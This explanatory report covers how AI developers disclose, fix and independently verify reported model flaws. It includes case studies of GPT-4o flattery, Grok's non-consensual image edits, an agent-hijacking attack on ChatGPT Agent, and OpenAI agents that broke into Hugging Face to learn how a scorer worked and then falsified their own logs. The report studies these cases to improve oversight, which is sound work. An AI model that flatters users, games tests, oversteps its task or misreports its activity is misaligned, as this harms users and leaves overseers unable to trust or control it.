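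Suppose a developer receives a jailbreak on day 0, adds a filter on day 10 and releases a retrained model on day 150. Under Project Zero's rule, the details would become public on day 40 if the filter counts as a patch, or on day 90 if it doesn't. CERT/CC would normally publish them on day 45. On all three dates, the filter would be the old model's only protection against the published jailbreak, and it might not stop a paraphrase.

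The account of the flaw and the harmful request should have separate publication dates. Retraining is a good reason to withhold the request until day 150, but not to conceal for that long that the flaw exists, which versions have it and what the filter has achieved. A developer that wants the request withheld for more than 90 days should give its reason and a new date. A developer that disputes the finding cannot cite retraining as a reason for delay, because it has nothing to retrain.

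The seven-day rule for active attacks also works well for AI, as long as it requires only temporary protection. A developer is unlikely to retrain a large model in a week, but it can switch off a feature, suspend an agent's access to a tool or warn users in that time.

The 30 days for installing a patch matter less for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can update it for everyone at once. Makers of apps that use a fixed older version still need time to switch. For *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, no waiting period is long enough to get every copy replaced. Responsible users will install the new version, but anyone who wants the harmful behavior can keep using the old one.

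### When the law requires a report

The deadlines above are voluntary. Three laws add compulsory reports to government, mostly after something has gone wrong.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as applied by its code of practice | A serious incident that a model caused or is reasonably suspected of having caused | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | EU AI Office | Yes |
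| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | State of New York | No, from January 1, 2027 |

In the EU, the binding duty is in Article 55 of the AI Act and applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk". The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers only a separate duty for high-risk AI systems. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. According to a statement by its chairs, published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they drafted these rules assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would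 be subject to them. The AI Act's duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The shortest deadline is two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure such as a power grid. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a company need only reasonably suspect that its model caused the disruption. A serious cybersecurity breach has a five-day deadline, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies must also report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) states that they must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days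 of resolving it.

Signatories must also watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents. An external finding that contains evidence of real harm can therefore start the time limit for reporting. For example, a journalist might obtain chat records suggesting that a chatbot's advice put someone in the hospital. The developer would not have to accept the journalist's conclusion before reporting the case, since suspicion is enough. Under the code, a report is also not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies less afraid to file one, although it may not stop a plaintiff from citing the report in court.

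SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives loss of control and malicious misuse as examples of what developers must report, but the statute's definition is narrower. Loss of control and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and the statute excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it.

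A finder can report directly to the state, because SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public as well as from developers, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. Checking whether the developer has reported is harder, because the reports are exempt from California's public-records law, although the state may share them with the legislature and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The office's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on January 1, 2027, as the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* shows. So if a developer hasn't mentioned a report to the state as of December 2026, that isn't evidence that it didn't make one.

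New York's 72-hour deadline is the shortest of the three for most incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul's office gave that figure when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so developers have no duty to report under it before then.

Most external findings fall outside these laws because they describe flaws rather than incidents. For example, neither the CCDH test nor Palisade's shutdown experiments harmed anyone. Even a reliable jailbreak for weapons instructions would not normally trigger an incident report until someone used it. Such a finding may lead an EU signatory to reassess its model's risks, but it does not start the 2-to-15-day reporting period. A developer can therefore meet its reporting duties without telling anyone about a dangerous flaw.

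### Withholding and publishing detail

A working jailbreak is often just text that anyone can paste into a chatbot, whereas a software exploit often takes some skill to use. The same text may also work on other companies' models and on old downloaded copies. These are good reasons to withhold prompts, as the US Government Accountability Office did when it published its 2026 test of four chatbots. CERT/CC also warns that announcing flaws without evidence of exploitation may not serve public safety.

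Without disclosure, users cannot protect themselves from the problem and outsiders cannot check the fix. Publication also puts pressure on the company. Project Zero observed one vendor responding 40% faster over seven years of reports about the same product, and another doubling how often it issued security updates. These are the team's own observations, and the vendors may have had other reasons to improve. According to CERT/CC, finders who see no responsible way to publish often feel forced to publish everything to make the vendor act. Too much secrecy can therefore lead to harmful details becoming public while the problem remains unfixed.

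These arguments mostly concern different information, so they conflict less than they seem to. The danger comes from disclosing the method, while users and outside critics can make good use of the severity, affected versions, dates and test results. A developer can publish all of these and withhold the wording of the requests and any dangerous answers.

Project Zero has tried something similar since July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires. It releases no technical details before the deadline. Willis calls the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", but concedes that it may bring unwelcome attention to vendors when only they can fix the problem.

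Even an alert about an AI model can help people misuse it. An attacker learns little about where a software bug is from the name of the affected program. But if a developer announces that its chatbot sometimes gives out instructions for making a particular toxin, thousands of people can start asking for them. For the most dangerous subjects, the first notice should name only a broad category and a severity level.

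Withholding the method also makes the published results harder to check. SB 53 has a useful rule for the safety documents it requires developers to publish. A developer may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Developers could treat withheld prompts the same way. They could also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompts, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text changes. When the prompts are released, readers could use the hash to confirm that they are the ones the developer tested.

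### DeepSeek's exposed database

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Although the finding was a data exposure rather than model misbehavior, DeepSeek's response is an unusually clear example of a company fixing a problem without communicating about it.

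The database held more than a million log entries dating back to January 6, including users' chat histories and secret keys in plain text. A visitor could take full control of it. Wiz says that it looked only far enough to establish what was there, that it told DeepSeek immediately, and that DeepSeek promptly secured the database. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that the database was closed within about 30 minutes of Wiz making contact and that DeepSeek never replied to Wiz.

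DeepSeek secured the database about as fast as anyone could ask, but it failed to communicate with Wiz, which had reported the problem. Wiz could see that the database had been closed, but only DeepSeek could say how long it had been open and whether anyone else had copied the logs. People whose conversations were in the database needed those answers, as did anyone whose keys might need replacing. DeepSeek may have notified some of them privately, even though it said nothing to Wiz.

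Closing the database also made it safe for Wiz to publish exactly where the database had been and how the researchers had found it. A developer that fixes its model can't assume that publishing a jailbreak is safe, because the jailbreak may still work on other models.

### A checklist for the public response

A public response should let an outsider follow the case without asking the company. The six entries below are similar to the elements ISO/IEC 29147 lists for security notices, which include the affected products, the severity, the remedy and a revision history. The entries also apply to a disputed finding. The developer would then report how many runs failed to show the behavior, and could give "none" as the action taken if it explained why. The example is invented.

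| Entry | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Date received | When the report arrived and when the developer acknowledged it | Received March 3, acknowledged March 4 |
| What the developer reproduced | The number of runs and failures, and the scoring rule | Harmful answers in 12 of 50 runs of the original requests, by the finder's scoring rule |
| Affected versions | Versions and access routes, including any not yet tested | Version 2.1 in the app and the programming interface; version 2.0 not yet tested |
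| Action taken | What changed, where and on what date | Filter added to the app on March 12; no change yet to the programming interface |
| Remaining risk | Severity, the failure rate after the change, and what users should do meanwhile | High severity; 4 of 50 runs still fail in the app; businesses using the programming interface should add their own filter |
| Next update | A date, even if there may be nothing new to report | April 17, or earlier if there is evidence of misuse |

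## Judging whether the fix addresses the problem

When a developer announces that it has added a filter or updated a model, readers learn what the developer did but not how much safer the product is. The improvement in safety depends on what the fix can change and whether it works for requests other than those in the report.

### What each remedy can change

Developers have six main remedies and often combine them.

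| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Replaces the current model with an earlier version | Any flaw the earlier version already had |
| Instructions to the model | Changes the *system prompt*, text that the model receives before each conversation | What the model learned in training, and apps that supply their own instructions |
| Input or output filter | Blocks requests or answers that a separate program classifies as harmful | The model itself, and whatever the filter fails to recognize |
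| Product limit | Removes a feature or restricts who can use it | The same feature in other products, and misuse by people who still have access |
| Retraining | Changes how the model tends to respond, wherever it runs | Copies of the old version, and cases unlike the training examples |
| Withdrawal | Takes the model or product out of service | Copies that other people have downloaded |

The first four can take effect within hours or days. Retraining takes longer, but it is the only one that improves the model itself, so it reaches every product that uses the new version. Its results are also hard to predict. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test of sycophancy in conversation, cites research in which carefully filtered training data still produced sycophantic models, and concludes that nobody has yet established a fix for sycophancy at the training stage.

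Temporary containment reduces the harm while the developer looks for the cause. A lasting correction either removes the cause or adds a safeguard that the developer intends to maintain. A filter written overnight to catch one phrase is containment, but one that the developer tests, updates and applies in every product can be a lasting correction, even if the model would still misbehave without it. A rollback is usually containment, because the developer will want to release the removed improvements again, and the flaw may come back with them.

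Starting with containment is sensible, as long as the developer says the measure is temporary. Otherwise users may assume the problem has been fixed.

### Does the fix cover the example or the class?

A report usually contains a few examples of a wider class of behavior. In the CCDH test, the class was helping a supposed 13-year-old plan violence, and the testers tried only some of the ways to ask for that help. The most important question about any fix is whether it covers the whole class or just the reported examples.

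The developer therefore has to define the class, preferably before starting on the fix. Almost any patch will pass if the definition is too narrow, and none will if it is as broad as "harmful answers". The finder's account of what the model should have done is a good place to start.

Next, the developer needs two sets of requests from that class, one for building the fix and one for testing it. The people building the fix should not see the test set until they have finished. Otherwise, a good result may only mean that the model or filter has learned those particular requests. The result is more believable if an outsider with suitable access holds the test set.

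In a hypothetical example, a developer receives a report of a prompt that produces a harmful answer 24% of the time. The developer adds a filter and runs three tests before and after the change.

| Test | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to the reported prompt | 12 of 50 (24%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| Harmful answers to unseen variants, one run each | 44 of 200 (22%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
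| Refusals of harmless requests on the same subject | 4 of 200 (2%) | 18 of 200 (9%) |

The developer could truthfully say that the reported prompt no longer worked in its tests. By the rule of three, the prompt's true failure rate is now below about 6%. But the failure rate for unseen variants fell by less than a third. If attempts are independent, someone who tries five different variants still has a 56% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, down from 71% before the fix.

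Even that small improvement is uncertain. With 200 variants in each test, the 95% interval for the seven-point drop is about −1 to 15 points, so the filter may not have reduced failures on the variants at all. With 1,000 variants in each test and the same rates, the interval would be about 4 to 10 points. The developer could then be confident that the filter had helped a little, but the failure rate would still be 15%.

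Before the fix, the reported prompt and the variants failed at nearly the same rate, so the large gap afterwards indicates a narrow patch.

### How to vary the requests

Paraphrases should keep the harmful aim but change the wording. Several people should write them, since one person tends to reuse the same phrases. Some should make the request indirectly, for example by presenting it as fiction or splitting it into harmless-looking steps.

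When a fix is tested in other languages, a fluent speaker should check both the translated requests and the answers. A model may fail to give dangerous help in a language only because it writes that language badly, and the next version may write it better. Trying harmless requests in the same language helps distinguish a working safeguard from a lack of ability.

**Longer conversations** matter because safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI has acknowledged that its guardrails are less effective in long conversations, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. A simple test is to put the same request in the first, tenth and twentieth messages and compare the failure rates. An *adaptive test*, in which the tester bases each new request on the model's last answer, is closer to what a persistent user would do.

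**Other products and the programming interface** need separate tests, since their safeguards may differ. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured how large the difference can be. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, on subjects such as conspiracy theories and delusions of grandeur, with another AI model playing the user. For half of the conversations, research assistants copied that model's messages into the ordinary ChatGPT website by hand. The other half went through the programming interface, using versions that OpenAI offers for evaluating the chatbot's behavior.

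Harmful behaviors such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions were nearly twice as intense when ChatGPT-4o was used through the programming interface as on the website. The model also referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website. For ChatGPT-5, the website performed worse, but the difference was smaller. A developer therefore can't assume that its app is always safer than the programming interface, or that a good result on one applies to the other. The ratios are rough, since each condition had only 14 conversations and the two human graders agreed only moderately.

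### The cost of refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would pass every test above. A developer should therefore also report how the fix affects harmless requests, especially those that resemble the harmful ones, such as a novelist's question about a poisoning.

In the hypothetical example, the filter reduced harmful answers to variants by seven percentage points and raised refusals of harmless requests by the same amount. Whether this is a good trade depends on how many requests of each kind users send. If 1% of a million requests on the subject are harmful, the filter prevents 700 harmful answers and refuses 69,300 more harmless requests, or 99 for every harmful answer prevented. If half of the requests are harmful, the ratio is one to one. Only the developer has the logs needed to estimate the share of harmful requests, so it should publish that estimate with the refusal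 rates.

A ratio of 99 to one might be acceptable for help with a biological weapon, but it would be absurd for insults.

Besides causing refusals, a fix can make a model respond worse to users' feelings. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models in conversations where a simulated user pressed for agreement, with another model as judge. They scored sycophancy separately from whether the model acknowledged the user's feelings accurately and respectfully. When they instructed the models to prioritize facts, sycophancy failures fell from 53.8% to 7.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra. But failures on the second measure, which include cold or dismissive replies, rose from 0.9% to 25.5% for Sol and reached 15.5% for Astra. A test that measured only sycophancy would have shown the improvement and missed these other failures.

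### The GPT-4o flattery case

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of extreme flattery. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), ChatGPT praised a business plan to sell excrement on a stick and endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. One user wrote that after an hour of conversation, ChatGPT insisted he was a messenger from God.

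OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company monitored the update for two days and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The prompt change was a containment measure. Fortune (2025) reported that the old instructions encouraged the model to match the user's tone, while the new ones told it to be honest and avoid flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that such instructions might only hide the flattery.

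OpenAI published two accounts of the cause. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The second, on May 2, was more specific. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several *reward signals*, and the model learns to produce answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

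OpenAI's explanation may be incomplete. Georgetown Law quotes an OpenAI model designer who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Neither of the company's accounts lists the system message among the causes.

OpenAI openly acknowledged that it had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, considered this the biggest mistake, because OpenAI had trusted automated tests and user trials over the people who noticed the problem.

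The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioral problems block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The rollback removed the update for everyone, but sycophancy predated it. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge describes complaints building over about ten days before OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged the problem, and rising steeply after the update. By that timeline, some users were already complaining about the version OpenAI restored.

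Early retests did not show how much sycophancy remained. After the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether she was a god and received a sober answer, but this was only one question, of the most obvious kind. On May 8, Adler (posting as sjadler, 2025) asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them, and whether the problem had really gone away. OpenAI's accounts contain no sycophancy rate for the update, the restored version or any other model, so neither question can be answered from them. According to Georgetown Law, by the end of July the company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone to verify them.

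Later evidence shows real but uneven progress. Kirgis and colleagues found about three times as much harmful behavior from ChatGPT-4o as from ChatGPT-5 on the ChatGPT website, but ChatGPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely challenged the user. When they tested the same version through the programming interface two months apart, its behavior reversed completely, so a good result may not last even when the version's name stays the same. The broader problem remained in September 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of 53.8% in Pulipaka and colleagues' test without the added instruction. That test used deliberately difficult conversations, so the figure does not describe ordinary use.

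A developer could also make its model sound less flattering without making its advice any better. According to Fortune (2026), a *Science* study of sycophantic advice varied the chatbot's tone while keeping the content the same, and the results did not change. Tests of a sycophancy fix should therefore check whether the model still endorses bad decisions, as well as its tone.

### The Grok image case

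In early January 2026, people used a new image-editing feature of xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs without their consent. Grok's account on X, xAI's social network, posted the results publicly. Industry watchdogs cited in Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) said this happened thousands of times per hour at the peak.

By January 3, Grok's account had posted that "lapses in safeguards" had been found and that urgent fixes were under way (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). The chatbot may have generated that post itself, so the post is weak evidence of what xAI's staff knew or planned. On January 4, the company blamed users in a statement. Punishing users may deter some of them, but it doesn't change what the chatbot will produce for the rest.

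The company limited image generation and editing the following week. On January 14, it announced measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The measures applied to all users on X, including paying subscribers.

The announcement concerned the Grok account on X, but people could also use Grok through its own app and website. Researchers and journalists soon tested both, and WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* reported that the app and website still seemed able to produce "undress"-style images. Paul Bouchaud of the nonprofit AI Forensics said his team could generate nudity on the website in ways that no longer worked on X. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais,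 2026) reported a think tank's finding that most of the user-generated Grok content it examined in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. That finding alone doesn't show how many of the images depicted real people without their consent.

Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* describes a more controlled test. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked Grok for sexualized or humiliating versions. They told it that the people shown had not consented. This tested the safeguard without using pictures of unwilling people.

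| Dates in January 2026 | Requests | Sexualized images produced |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| 27 to 28 | 43 | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the first 45 successes, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined identical or nearly identical requests.

Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second round came from a change to the product or from chance. The 95% interval for the 14-point difference runs from about −3 to 32 points, so chance could explain the difference. The first round also began on the day of the company's announcement, so some requests may have reached Grok before every change took effect. The second round doesn't have that problem, and Grok still complied with two thirds of the requests in it.

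Across both rounds, Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times, but it described the request as inappropriate only seven times. In the other 17 cases, it gave no response, returned a generic error or produced images of different people. Testers should record these outcomes separately from refusals, because failures caused by an overloaded server can be mistaken for the effect of a safeguard.

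Britain's media regulator had already called the announcement a welcome development, though it continued its investigation, and the Philippines and Malaysia had responded by lifting their blocks on Grok. The European Commission said it would assess the changes carefully and opened an investigation on January 26. X and xAI did not tell Reuters what they had changed between the two rounds, and xAI repeatedly replied, "Legacy Media Lies".

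### Comparing the two responses

| | GPT-4o flattery | Grok images |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Temporary fix two days after full release; rollback began the next day | Main restrictions at least 11 days after the first reports |
| Cause | A provisional explanation, based on changes in training | No explanation in reply to Reuters' questions |
| Coverage | Removed the update for all ChatGPT users; sycophancy remained in later models | Reduced public images on X; the chatbot still produced them |
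| Candor | Admitted missing tests and a bad decision, but published no failure rates | Blamed users, then dismissed press questions |

OpenAI's problem was easier to fix, because it had grown sharply worse with one update and the company still had the previous version. But xAI also had a quick option, because the abuse depended on a new feature that the company could have switched off everywhere while it worked on better safeguards.

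Both companies first dealt with the most visible part of the problem. OpenAI at least named the suspected cause and the missing tests in its accounts, so outsiders knew what to test next. xAI described one blocked route in its announcement, and outsiders had to find the open ones themselves.

### When leaving a flaw unfixed is defensible

A developer may reasonably leave a flaw in place if the harm is minor and every remedy it has tried would do users more harm than good. It may also wait if the available fix would create a worse problem, or if it plans to withdraw the affected version within days. Being unable to fix the flaw completely is a weaker reason. Adler told Fortune in 2025 that nobody could yet fully solve sycophancy, and he may well have been right, but OpenAI could still reduce it, measure what remained and warn users.

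A developer needs a much better reason to leave a flaw unfixed when it harms children or people who don't use the product. An adult who knows that a chatbot flatters people can discount its praise or use another product. The people in Grok's images had no such choice, since many of them may never have used Grok.

A developer's claim that it has no practical fix is easier to check when competitors offer similar products. Three rival chatbots declined Reuters' requests, so xAI could not plausibly have argued that refusing them was impossible. It could have argued that its rivals also refuse too many harmless edits, such as putting a swimmer in a bikini for an advertisement. Reuters did not test that, and xAI would have needed to provide the evidence.

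A developer that decides against a fix should publish, along with the usual notice of the remaining risk, the remedies it tried and how each affected responses to harmful and harmless requests. It should also state what would change its mind, such as the first confirmed injury or a filter that refuses fewer than 1% of harmless requests, and set a date to reconsider. If it has tried no remedy, it should say so and explain why it expects the harm to be too small to justify trying one.

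## Independent checks of the developer's account

A developer that publishes its failure rates and explains its reasoning is still reporting on its own work. An outside check helps only if the checker is free to contradict the developer, and calling a check independent doesn't guarantee that. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, described its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as independent. It also disclosed that it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the evaluation.

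### Six questions about independence

| Question | Answer that should make a reader cautious |
|---|---|
| Who chose the checker? | The developer, from groups that hope to work with it again |
| Who paid? | The developer, with the fee or future work depending on the result |
| Who set the scope? | The developer, leaving out the events or products that matter most |
| Who controlled access? | The developer, which also selected the evidence |
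| Who could edit or delay publication? | The developer, for any reason and with no time limit |
| Who holds the raw data? | Only the developer, so nobody else can repeat the analysis |

Few checks do well on all six, and a bad answer does not make the result false. For example, companies pay the accountants who audit their books. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules out payment that depends on the findings, but not all payment. It also rules out evaluators that a leading AI company owns or governs, or that do other significant business with one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not hold equity in the company.

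A check's scope and publication terms deserve the most attention. Even an honest, unpaid checker can give a misleading picture if the developer lets it examine only what the developer has already fixed. If the developer can delete findings without disclosing it, readers can't tell whether a favorable report is complete. A checker can reduce this problem by publishing its terms with the developer and marking every redaction.

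### The original finder as a retester

The person who reported a flaw is often the best person to repeat the test. They have the original requests, know the scoring rule and may notice a small change in the model's behavior that someone else would miss. Reuters ran both rounds of its Grok tests, so it could compare the answers.

The person or group that found a flaw also has a stake in whether it is judged fixed. An advocacy group may be reluctant to say that a developer it campaigns against has fixed the problem. A researcher who worked on the repair with the developer may be too ready to declare success. Even a finder with no such motive may miss what the first test missed, or widen the definition of the flaw after seeing the fix.

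A good arrangement is for the finder to rerun the original requests under the original rule while someone else writes new variants. A third person can then score all the answers without knowing which version of the model produced them. If the scorer's failure count differs from the finder's, the two should publish both counts and explain the cases where they disagree.

### What each level of access can test

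| Access | Claims it can test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Whether ordinary users can still get the reported behavior | Its cause, and how many people it has affected |
| Developer interface | Failure rates over many runs of a stated version | Whether the app's own filters and instructions work |
| Safeguards switched off | Whether the model itself improved, and how much each safeguard adds | How well the complete product protects people |
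| Internal logs | When the behavior began, how often it occurred and what the company's monitors recorded | Why the model learned it, and anything the logs failed to capture |
| Staff interviews | What employees knew, how they made decisions and which records to request | Anything they don't know or won't discuss |
| Training records | Whether the developer's explanation of the cause fits what it did in training | Whether the repaired model behaves well in use |

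For example, a developer may claim that it retrained a model to refuse a dangerous request. A tester with an ordinary account can confirm the refusals but can't tell whether they come from the model or from a filter in front of it. If the tester can repeat the test with the filter off and the model complies as often as it did before retraining, the retraining didn't work, and every product that uses the model without that filter still has the flaw.

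Evaluators can also learn where to look by interviewing staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said employees "help you find your blind spots", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Evaluators should check employees' accounts against the logs, since people forget things and may want to protect their employer.

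Training records matter most when a developer blames a particular reward or dataset, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o flattery case. These records also cover models the public never sees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that summer's intrusion into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates models for deceptive behavior, was preparing to do embedded evaluation itself, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But the paper is right about this case, because most of the agents involved ran on a research model OpenAI did not intend to release.

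### Two government institutes and ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI had early access to the product and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. CAISI's staff first thought that attackers could not use them, but then combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself and succeeded in about half of their attempts. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the agent's computer session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

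CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. That is impressively fast, but in its account OpenAI does not say that CAISI tried the attack again, or give a success rate after the fix. A retest would have taken little effort. If the attack still worked half the time, the chance of ten independent attempts all failing would be only about one in a thousand.

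NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" (NIST, 2025) but referred readers to the companies' posts. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) welcomed the posts and also referred readers to them. These statements give some support to OpenAI's general account, but readers still depend on OpenAI for the claim that the repair worked.

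The evidence is better for OpenAI's work with UK AISI, which began testing safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI supplied unreleased safeguard prototypes and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off individual protections so the testers could test the rest. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports and attacked the safeguards again after OpenAI strengthened them. The two teams met about once a week.

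By OpenAI's account, UK AISI concluded that the complete system had become substantially stronger. Attacks that worked across many requests still existed near the end of testing, but developing them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI infers that it would probably catch and ban a real attacker before the attack was ready. That is plausible, but OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, so they measured only the warnings. OpenAI also doesn't give success rates from before and after the changes or say how many of the reported vulnerabilities it fixed.

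Neither institute depends on OpenAI for funding, but both worked under voluntary agreements, so OpenAI still controlled their access to anything the public could not use.

### The Hugging Face investigation

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and data, disclosed that somebody had broken into its systems. On July 20, OpenAI said the intruders were probably its own AI agents, which had attacked Hugging Face without permission while taking a test of hacking skills. This was an incident as well as a flaw, because the agents had entered a real company's network.

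OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. On August 26, the two groups published a joint report and OpenAI published its own. The joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of the investigation in enough detail to answer the six questions.

| Question | Answer in the Hugging Face investigation |
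|---|---|
| Who chose the checkers? | OpenAI invited them |
| Who paid? | They took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models |
| Who set the scope? | OpenAI chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and the parties agreed on seven questions |
| Who controlled access? | OpenAI, which supplied the data over six days in its offices |
| Who could edit or delay publication? | OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information except the general scope and terms |
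| Who holds the raw data? | OpenAI |

### What the investigators learned

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The Decoder reported in July that, by OpenAI's account, the agents broke in to steal answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. This affects the remedy, because protecting the answers better would not remove that reason for breaking in.

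OpenAI had requested one of the seven questions, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehavior. The test did contribute, because agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of its target programs were impossible to break into in the required way. But the agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their tasks and did it anyway, so the faulty test is only a partial excuse.

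The investigators read, directly or with software, more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. For that visit and the next, the investigators had about 285 agent records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they objected that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records on the third visit, chosen by a simpler and broader search. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Ajeya Cotra of METR said the team learned how the agents had organized themselves only on its last day at OpenAI. If OpenAI had kept to the original schedule, the published account would not have included this.

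The team could not search OpenAI's systems itself, so it checked whether the company had given it enough data. It drew 100 random messages from the board and searched its dataset for the agent that wrote each one. It estimated that the agents in the dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main board. Any investigator who relies on a developer's records can run a similar check if a second set of records exists for comparison.

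The investigators couldn't use the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the model under different conditions to test their explanations.

The records were also partly unreliable because some agents had learned to falsify parts of their own activity logs. At least 7% of the records contained small trial falsifications. The investigators found no larger ones but could not rule them out. They also had to give much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. These assistants missed data, invented differences between datasets and tended to accept the attackers' view of events.

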